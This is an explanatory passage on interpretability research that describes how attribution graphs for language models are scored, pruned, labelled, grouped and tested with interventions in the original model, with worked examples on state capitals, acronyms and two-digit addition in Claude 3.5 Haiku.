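An edge shows only a direct effect, but a token can also affect the answer through a chain of features. To combine the direct and indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge, then rescale the edges into each node so they sum to 1. If a feature's only incoming edges are 4 from a token and −1 from an error node, they become 0.8 and 0.2.

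Consider a toy graph with one token, two features and one output, after this rescaling:

| Node | Share of input from each source |
|---|---|
| Feature F1 | 0.8 from the token, 0.2 from an error node |
| Feature F2 | 0.5 from F1, 0.5 from another error node |
| Output | 0.6 from F1, 0.4 from F2 |

The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. F2 has one path, of strength 0.4, so its influence is 0.4. F1 has a direct path of strength 0.6 and a path through F2 of strength 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so its influence is 0.8.

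The token reaches the output only through F1, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The error node that feeds F1 has an influence of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the one that feeds F2 has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, for a total of 0.36. The influences of the token and the errors add up to 1 because every path traced back from the output must end at one of them.

For a real graph, a matrix does the same sum. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then $A$ contains the paths of one step, $A^2$ the paths of two steps, and so on:

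$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $B$ gives the total influence of one node on another, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If there are several output nodes, the researchers average over them, weighting each by its probability.

Taking absolute values removes the sign of each effect, so a node with high influence might have made the model's answer less likely. The first error node above would have an influence of 0.16 whether it raised or lowered F1's activation. To find the direction of an effect, researchers have to look at the original edges.

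### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths that run from tokens to output entirely through features. The calculation weights paths by strength instead of counting them. Since nothing leads into an error node, a path that starts at a token cannot pass through one. The replacement score is therefore the tokens' share of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues confirm this in a note on path lengths. The toy graph's replacement score is 0.64.

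The completeness score looks at each node's inputs separately. It is the fraction of those inputs that come from tokens or features, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output:

$$C = \frac{\sum_n I_n (1 - \epsilon_n)}{\sum_n I_n}$$

Here $I_n$ is the influence of node $n$, and $\epsilon_n$ is the share of the node's input that comes from error nodes. The sum covers the features and the output. The output is weighted by its probability, which we can take to be 1 in the toy graph.

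| Node | Influence | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| F2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 1.84 |

The completeness score is 1.84 / 2.2, about 0.84, compared with a replacement score of 0.64. Completeness is higher because errors compound in the replacement score. In a chain of ten nodes where each node receives 90 percent of its input from the one before it and 10 percent from an error node, completeness is 0.90, because that is the share at every node. The replacement score is $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, because a path from the token keeps only 90 percent of its strength at each step. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving "partial credit".

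Compounding also explains why the cross-layer transcoder and the per-layer ones had almost equal completeness scores in the example (0.80 and 0.78), even though their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Similar errors at each step can add up to a larger error over the longer paths of per-layer transcoders. The replacement score is therefore more relevant for tracing an answer all the way back to the prompt, while completeness is more useful for judging whether the researcher can see most of the inputs to the important features.

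Matching the original model's output more closely does not always improve these scores. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report fine-tuning a transcoder for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This reduced a measure of the gap between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* reports a similar result for reconstruction error. Features trained to describe both single tokens and whole conversation turns scored better on turn-level graphs than ordinary features averaged over a turn, even though their error on single tokens was slightly higher (0.167 against 0.162).

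Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness, because a transcoder that reproduced every MLP output by the wrong method would still score close to 1 on both.

### Pruning the graph

The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two steps. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its rescaled weight by its target's influence, and keep the top edges that together account for about 98 percent of the total score.

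With these settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the model's behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

To measure the loss, the researchers count everything they removed as error. If they pruned F2 from the toy graph, the token would keep only its path through F1 to the output, and the replacement score would fall from 0.64 to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For a real prompt, which the model completes with the acronym "IASG", they report the effect of four thresholds:

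| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand and call it arbitrary. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists the same defaults of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, so many published graphs probably share them. The table suggests that keeping more nodes would often be worthwhile. A graph with 137 nodes takes more work to read than one with 55, but completeness rises from 0.70 to 0.83.

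Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. The joint review found that relying on this alone gave worse graphs than combining it with pruning. It recommends training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants to keep, then pruning the rest.

Pruning can make an accurate explanation look false. Suppose a model's explanation includes carrying the 1, but the pruned graph contains no feature for carrying. The feature may have been active but pruned because its influence was just below the threshold. A researcher should check the full graph, including features with little influence, before concluding that a step is missing.

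The diagrams in papers are smaller still, because researchers select the part of the pruned graph they find interesting. For example, a diagram of addition may leave out features that recognise the prompt as a maths problem. The model needs these features, but they don't help explain how it adds. This is a sensible way to present a finding, but the full graph's scores don't apply to the diagram, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't calculate scores for these diagrams.

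### Naming the features

The graph calculation gives each feature a number, and a person or a language model has to work out what the feature represents. To do this, Ameisen and colleagues use the texts on which the feature is most active, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the nodes it connects to in the graph.

The easiest features to label are close to the input or the output. One feature is active only on "digital" and related words such as "digitize", so its label is "digital". Another is active on many different tokens whose only common property is that "dag" comes next. Its examples include the coating Aquadag and the Mesdag museum in The Hague, which have nothing to do with acronyms. The feature also raises the probability of "dag" more than that of any other token, so its label is "say dag".

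Features in the middle of the network are harder to label. One is active on the first letters of uppercase strings that do not seem to be acronyms, and the tokens it suppresses most look like parts of acronyms, so Ameisen and colleagues tentatively label it as suppressing acronyms. Some features have no single meaning. One responds to Michael Jordan but more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers still include it among the Michael Jordan features because its response to Michael Jordan is what matters for the prompt.

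It is easy to mislabel a feature. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one arithmetic feature "the sum ends in 5" when the correct label was "6 plus 9". Both labels fitted the examples they saw, in which the number after the feature's activation ended in 5. A sum such as 7 + 8 distinguishes the two labels, because it also ends in 5 but doesn't have the digits 6 and 9.

They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on a grid of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums ending in 5 would appear as diagonal stripes covering 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, while a feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order, would appear as separate points covering 200.

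This error would change the account of how the model adds. A feature for "6 plus 9" is part of the step that works out the last digit, like an entry in a table of memorised additions, while a feature for "the sum ends in 5" represents the result of that step. A researcher who used the wrong label would place the result too early in the process and miss the step that produces it.

Ameisen and colleagues made other mistakes. They had trouble telling apart features that estimate a sum at different levels of precision, and they couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were common in the sample texts. They ask how much worse the problem must be for features about refusing requests, which may have dozens of slight variations.

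They also report that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal a lot of structure in the graphs. That seems plausible for coarse claims, such as that the model found Texas before Austin. The finding is less reassuring for checking a detailed explanation, where the disagreement may be about exactly which step the model took.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Even with good labels, a graph often has several features that play the same role. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Their differences don't matter for this prompt, because all three help the model write a D. Ameisen and colleagues group such features into a supernode and treat it as a single unit.

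The edge between two supernodes is the average total input that a feature in the target group receives from the source group. Features that receive a larger share of their input from outside their own group count for more in this average.

Supernodes are necessary partly because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns many narrow features where a person would expect a single general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general "say during" feature should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was. Each "say during" feature was active on only some, perhaps because it stood for a particular kind of context in which the word comes next.

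Larger transcoders have narrower features, so a smaller one might give more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. For example, a feature for US cities may stay inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether a model uses the same mechanism on two prompts. The two graphs might share no features even though each contains a group that fits the label "say during". The comparison then depends on whether the researcher was right to group those features together.

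Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping features. They group features that are active in similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on which property matters for their claim. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction, but they leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

This flexibility helps researchers explore a graph, but it makes the graph a weaker check on a model's explanation. A researcher who expects to find carrying could group a few loosely related digit features and label them "carry", while someone who expects a lookup table might group the same features differently. Changing the features and observing the model's response can reveal a bad grouping, but only if the two interpretations predict different responses.

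### Automating labels and groups

Labeling and grouping features automatically would save time and could reduce the influence of a researcher's expectations. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They also found human labels more reliable than those from their automatic system. Two projects from 2026 have had better results.

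*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tests how features respond to variations on the original prompt. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five related prompts, called probes. Based on how each feature responds to the probes, fixed rules assign it one of four roles, such as detecting a particular word or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

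The probes help because a single prompt can be misleading. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature is active on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. In the probes it is also active on "the" and "as", but mainly where "capital" comes next, so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)".

Birardi and Paulo compared their result with a graph that people had annotated for the same prompt, using Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters:

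| | Probe prompting | Human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 458 of 1,182 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness score | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The automatic groups have higher scores, but they also contain more than twenty times as many features. Any reasonable method that keeps so much more of the graph will leave less of it unexplained, so the scores don't show that the groups themselves are better. Automatic grouping mainly saves labour, since an experienced person reportedly needs about two hours to read one graph.

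A fairer comparison used the groups to redirect the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin. Because the human annotation covered only the Dallas prompt, both versions of the test used automatic groups for the other state. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human groups for 38, while random sets of features never succeeded. This suggests that the automatic and human groups are about equally good on this task.

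Birardi and Paulo developed the rules on state capitals. Redirection worked for 72.8 percent of state pairs and 77.8 percent of book character pairs, but only 41.7 percent of product pairs and 18.9 percent of painting pairs.

The rules for naming features could also repeat the mistake from arithmetic. They name some features after the word that comes next, and a feature for adding 6 and 9 is often followed by a number ending in 5. The rules would avoid the mistake only if the probes happened to include a sum such as 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. But because the rules are fixed, a researcher can see which one produced a label and correct it.

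Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use neurons instead of transcoder features and have language models write the labels. They argue that researchers usually base labels on evidence that is too local, namely the text around the token where a feature is active and the words it directly promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

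For each neuron in the graph, ADAG calculates how much every token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. It groups two neurons only if they are similar in both respects, so neurons that respond to the same words but push towards opposite answers should end up in different groups. With 16 groups, 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposing effects on the answers, compared with 14 to 20 percent for standard clustering methods. The researchers have to choose the number of groups by hand.

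One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions. Arora and colleagues tested this on questions about state capitals and compared the results with human labels. The figures below are average correlations between predicted and actual behaviour, where 1 would be perfect:

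| What the label has to predict | Human labels | ADAG's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which answers the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On average, ADAG's labels were about as good as the human ones for inputs and better for outputs. Part of the lead may come from the selection step, since ADAG tries several descriptions and keeps the one that scores highest on this same measure. ADAG also did worse than people on some groups. For the group that people labelled "say Austin", ADAG's description scored 0.437 on inputs and the human label scored 0.665.

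I would still use a method like this to check a model's explanation, at least as a second opinion. The explanation can't influence the labels and groups if the software sets them without access to it. The language models that write the labels could still be biased towards familiar accounts, such as the school method of addition, so a researcher should test the important labels on cases where the rival interpretations differ.

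## Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with interventions. They change the activations of some features in the original model, run the rest of the network, and compare the result with what they expected from the graph.

The intervention has to take place in the original model. *DifFRACT* points out that the same experiment in the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition, because the graph came from that model.

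### Constrained patching

The original model has no transcoder features to adjust, so researchers change what its MLPs write. A feature's decoder vectors give the difference that a higher or lower activation would make to each MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues apply that difference with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record every MLP output and attention pattern.
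2. Choose a feature, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activation, and a range of layers.
3. Calculate the changed MLP outputs for those layers, once, from the recorded ones.
4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs fixed up to the end of the range. After that, let the MLPs compute as usual.

For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, the changed output at layer $k$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{k} = y^{k} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, d_s^{k}$$

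where $y^k$ is the recorded output and $d_s^k$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it. If the activation is 4, a factor of −1 takes it to −4, which means subtracting eight times the decoder vector at each layer in the range. The attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout, so this test has the same gap as the graph. It doesn't show how the change would have affected where the model attends.

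The method has to change a range of layers because an edge from a cross-layer feature combines what the feature writes to several layers. Changing a single layer would test only part of the edge. Features in the same supernode may also write to different layers.

Adding the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream at every layer while the model runs is simpler than constrained patching, but it can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept adds 1 to the stream in layer 2 and the MLP in layer 3 responds by adding another 1, for a total of 2. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can learn to reproduce both steps by writing 1 to each of layers 2 and 3. If a researcher adds both outputs during the run, the MLP in layer 3 still responds to the first one, and the total is 3. Constrained patching fixes the output of layer 3 in advance, so the MLP can't add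 its own response and the total stays at 2. Over many layers, the excess could become large.

The drawback of fixing the outputs is that it blocks knock-on effects inside the range. If the source feature is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the intervention can change a feature in layer 3, but that change can't spread through the MLPs in layers 4 and 5. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output, so the experiment wouldn't test how the model's MLPs respond.

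Iterative patching instead includes the knock-on effects. Researchers recalculate the features inside the range layer by layer, so that each can respond to earlier changes, and then put the resulting residual stream back into the original model. However, the knock-on effects inside the range then come from the transcoder, which is itself being tested. Errors can also build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it makes a more precise change.

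### The Dallas example

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text.

The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, features for "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate a group of Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. Together, these two groups raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and by activating a "say Austin" group. The shortcut is a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

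The researchers then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activation of the Texas and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results fit a mechanism in which one route supplies the state and another supplies the kind of answer.

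A swap tests the middle step more directly. If the answer depends on the Texas features, replacing them with another state's features should produce that state's capital. To find features for California, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento". Four other swaps also worked:

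| Place in the second prompt | Features that replaced Texas | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

Some swaps to places outside the United States needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into a mechanism that was handling a US state.

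The swap is better evidence than inhibition alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin" but few would make it answer "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" remained in the prompt, so the new state overrode whatever the shortcut contributed. The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes without an intervention, because a strong enough intervention could override a route that normally matters a good deal. If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would match a real part of the computation but leave out the shortcut.

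Other groups have since found similar results in open models. Arora and colleagues studied the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. Because they used plain neurons, their result doesn't depend on a transcoder.

Birardi and Paulo's swaps between US states succeeded for 72.8 percent of the 2,450 ordered pairs. They compared this result with two controls. Changing random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded for 0.7 percent of pairs. Changing the features with the highest influence in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels, succeeded for 4.2 percent. A swap therefore needs the right features, not just influential ones. Birardi and Paulo also let attention respond to the change, which is a harder test than holding it fixed.

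The success rate counts the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair, including a search for a better intervention strength whenever the default failed. The random features had a similar search, so the comparison is reasonable, but a single intervention chosen in advance would succeed less often. Some failures are also weak evidence against the graph. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, probably because the model seldom ranks their capitals first even without an intervention.

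### Automatic agreement and real tests

Some intervention results agree with the graph whether or not the graph describes the original model correctly. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating feature B, and a researcher inhibits A and sees B fall. With attention fixed, B's score is a sum of contributions from the residual stream, and inhibiting A removes A's contribution. The edge in the graph and the result of the experiment both come from multiplying A's decoder vectors by B's encoder vector, so they would agree even if those vectors corresponded to nothing the original model uses.

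The agreement is exact if the patched range ends at the layer where B reads the stream, and Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects are "nearly forced" more generally. What an experiment can reveal depends on where the affected feature is:

| Result of inhibiting A | What it tests |
|---|---|
| B falls, and B is inside the patched range | Almost nothing, because the direct effect is automatic |
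| B falls, and B is after the range | Whether mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the direct effect |
| C falls, and C is after the range | Whether a change in A has the expected knock-on effect |
| X becomes less likely | Whether the change reaches the model's answer |

Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder's measurements. By this standard, the fall in the Texas features after the researchers inhibited "Dallas" is weak evidence, since the graph has a direct edge between them. The changes in the model's output, to other state capitals and to "Sacramento", are much stronger evidence.

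A specific change in the output is more informative than a drop in the original answer's probability. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the research model's features for the last word of "Digital Analytics Group". The probability of "DAG" fell from 99 percent to about 1 percent, and "ADA" rose to 85 percent. The next most likely answers were "DAM" and "DAN". The model lost the G but kept the D and the A, as expected if each letter has its own path.

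Researchers can also check for effects that should be absent. The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and its graph has one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group affected the score for "basketball" strongly but the other group less. If the two groups had been on a single path, suppressing the earlier one should have greatly weakened the later one.

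If the model still answers "Austin" after some features are inhibited, those features may still have been relevant, because another mechanism may produce the same answer. Arora and colleagues therefore test a proposed circuit in both directions. They first replace every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and check that the behaviour remains. They then do the same to the neurons inside the circuit and check that it disappears. A circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B passed both tests almost perfectly on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. This method is more thorough than inhibiting a few groups of features, but it tests the circuit on a set of similar sentences and doesn't explain a single answer step by step.

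### How hard to push, and where

To test whether a feature mattered, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, rather than to zero, before the output changed much. When they added features that were not active on the prompt, they often used activations well above those features' usual levels.

They suspect that stronger pushes are needed because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's Texas signal has a strength of 10. The features carry 6 and the error nodes carry 4. Setting the features to zero leaves a signal of 4, which may be enough to produce "Austin". Reversing the features leaves 4 − 6 = −2.

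The size of a group also influences how much an intervention changes the answer. In the acronym example, the group for writing an A in second place had one feature, while the group for writing a D had six. Reversing the A group had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. This is partly because the A group acts on the answer through the group for writing "DA".

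These are reasonable explanations, but they make the experiments harder to interpret. A transcoder feature's activation can't normally fall below zero, so a large negative activation puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. The output may then change because the feature matters or because the intervention disrupted something else. A researcher who keeps increasing the strength of the intervention will probably change the output eventually. It helps to report results across the whole range of strengths and to intervene equally strongly on control features.

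Choosing the layer raises a similar problem. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end points for the patched range and used the one that suppressed the answer most. This is a sensible way to find an effect that constrained patching might otherwise block, but it biases the test towards a positive result. If the effect appears at only one of 15 end points, a reader who sees only that result will overestimate how well the graph did.

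The graph can also predict how the effect of an intervention changes with the last layer of its range. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. The effect of inhibiting "Analytics" should therefore level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13 and then shrink, because a longer range would block the later groups from responding. Checking the whole curve is a stricter test than checking its highest point. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their validation is coarser. They usually change several features at once and check whether the effects go in the right direction, although a graph implies a specific effect for every feature at every layer.

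### How often the predictions hold

Successful case studies can't show how reliable graphs are in general, because researchers choose which cases to present. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran three broader tests.

In the first test, the researchers set each feature to zero in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence, which counts all its paths through the graph, predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to prune the graph.

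The second test measured how features affect one another. The researchers again removed each feature on 20 prompts, this time with a patched range that always covered the feature's own layer and the next two. They compared the influence between each pair of features in the graph with the relative change in the later feature's activation. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if pairs with more influence always show larger effects.

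This is fairly strong agreement, and few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect. But the measure ignores the sign of an effect, and the ranking can be correct even when the sizes are badly wrong. Some of the later features must also have been inside the patched range, where direct effects agree automatically, so the correlation probably overstates how well graphs predict knock-on effects. *DifFRACT* ran a related test on its image generator, with per-layer transcoders, and reported comparable agreement.

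The third test compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the residual stream of both models at one token position, with attention fixed in both. Some changes came from altering an earlier feature, some followed a feature's encoder vector, and some were in random directions. At each later layer, the researchers subtracted the unchanged activations to find the net effect in each model. If $\Delta$ is the effect in the original and $\hat{\Delta}$ the effect in the replacement, the two measures of agreement are

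$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\hat{\Delta} \cdot \Delta}{\lVert \hat{\Delta} \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{\Delta} - \Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the effects point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Normalised error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction that nothing will change.

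One layer after the intervention, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the average normalised error about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so these averages are consistent with the replacement model getting the size of the effect about right and its direction somewhat wrong.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction gets gradually worse, while the error in size can become extreme. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators cause the size errors. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old one.

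Larger cross-layer transcoders were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reproduce MLP outputs more accurately. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their normalised error was lower after one layer, but errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

These results look worse than the case studies, probably in part because the case studies were an easier test. A group of features can push the answer in the expected direction even if the replacement model gets the exact effect on the stream wrong. The measurements give good reason to trust a graph about which groups matter and how they affect the next few layers, but much less reason to trust it about the exact sizes of effects or about a long chain whose intermediate steps nobody has tested.

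### A checklist for someone else's graph

1. Did the researchers intervene in the original model? Agreement within the local replacement model is automatic.
2. Did they settle the labels and groups before they saw the results?
3. Which of the reported effects are knock-on effects or changes in the output, and which are direct effects inside the patched range?
4. Did the output change to a specific answer that the researchers could have predicted, or did the original answer only become less likely?
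5. How strong was the push, how did they choose the layers, and what happened at other settings?
6. Did random features and highly influential features fail when the researchers gave them the same search over settings?
7. Could attention respond to the change? If not, the test says nothing about effects through attention patterns.
8. On how many prompts did they try the intervention, and how many failures do they report?

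## Worked example: a model that adds one way and describes another

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Addition suits the method unusually well because researchers can check each feature on every sum of two small numbers.

### Identifying features from 10,000 sums

For each feature that was active at the equals sign, Ameisen and colleagues plotted the same kind of grid that had exposed their mislabelled "6 plus 9" feature, with one number along each axis. They took the idea from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, who had plotted neurons in the same way. Different kinds of feature make different patterns:

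| Pattern on the grid | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced lines parallel to an axis | The last digit of one number | "ends in 9" |
| Evenly spaced points | The last digits of both numbers | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Evenly spaced diagonal lines | The last digit of the sum | "the sum ends in 5" |
| One diagonal band | The size of the sum | "the sum is near 92" |

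### The paths to 95

The graph begins with features for the two numbers. Some represent a number's last digit, some its approximate size, and some the number itself. The computation then splits into parallel paths.

The last-digit path is exact. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The size path is approximate. A feature for "add something near 57" activates one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". Another path works at a precision between these two.

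95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5, so the paths together identify an answer that no single path gives. Each path adds to the scores of the answers that fit it. For example, using invented numbers, if the size path adds 3 to every answer from 87 to 97 and the last-digit path adds 3 to every answer ending in 5, then 95 gets 6, while 85 and 92 get 3 each. The paths also activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which raises the score of 95 further.

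A graph for one sum can't show whether the model adds other numbers in the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features. These weights are the same for every prompt and measure how well one feature's output matches what another responds to. They are usually hard to interpret, because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers avoided much of this problem by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense, with features for the two numbers feeding lookup features, which fed features for the sum.

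### Why the model needs a lookup step

It would be simpler to go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5", but a single feature cannot do that. With attention fixed, the feature's score at the equals sign is the sum of a contribution from the first number, a contribution from the second and a constant:

$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

If two sums exchange their second numbers, the total of their scores therefore stays the same:

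$$h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)$$

Suppose the feature is active on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, whose sums end in 5. Both scores on the left are above the threshold, so at least one score on the right must be above it too. The sums on the right are 6 + 8 = 14 and 7 + 9 = 16, so the feature would also be active on a sum that does not end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

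Two steps get around this constraint. One lookup feature can respond to 6 and 9 and another to 7 and 8, and a later feature that takes input from both can then represent "the sum ends in 5". The constraint arises because neurons and transcoder features both add up their inputs, so there is reason to expect some intermediate step in the original model too, though it may split the computation differently.

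### What the interventions changed

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of each group of features in the original model:

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakened, the size path mostly survived, and the answer became 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The same paths weakened and survived, and the answer became 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakened and the last-digit path survived |
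| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The model's predictions spread over a range of about 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | The predictions spread over a wider range |

The new answers are more informative than the changes in later features, which tend to agree with the graph automatically. Both kept the 9 in the tens place and changed only the last digit, as we would expect if a separate path carries the size of the sum.

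The particular digits are harder to explain. The answer 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92. It answered 91, although 92 would have fitted the size estimate. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these digit patterns. The two results support a split between size and last digit, but they don't establish a rule for what the last-digit path does when one of its inputs is disrupted.

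Stronger evidence for the lookup feature comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, this time with the final digit they expected.

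The feature was also active at a point in a table of astronomical measurements where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. A feature that responded only to the format of a sum would not have been active there.

### Other studies of addition

Researchers using other methods have found broadly similar mechanisms in open models. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In that model, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get arithmetic right.

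They could match 91 percent of those neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". For 226 − 68, every rule that applies raises the score of 158 a little. Accuracy was 95 percent before any neurons were removed. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

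Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", which they distinguish from both a general algorithm and memorised answers. The mechanism resembles the mixture of size and last-digit features in Haiku. They acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, so the model's own categories may differ.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that they could describe a number's internal vector in three open models as a position on a straight line combined with positions on four circles. The positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix and argue that the models add by rotating along it, like the hand of a clock.

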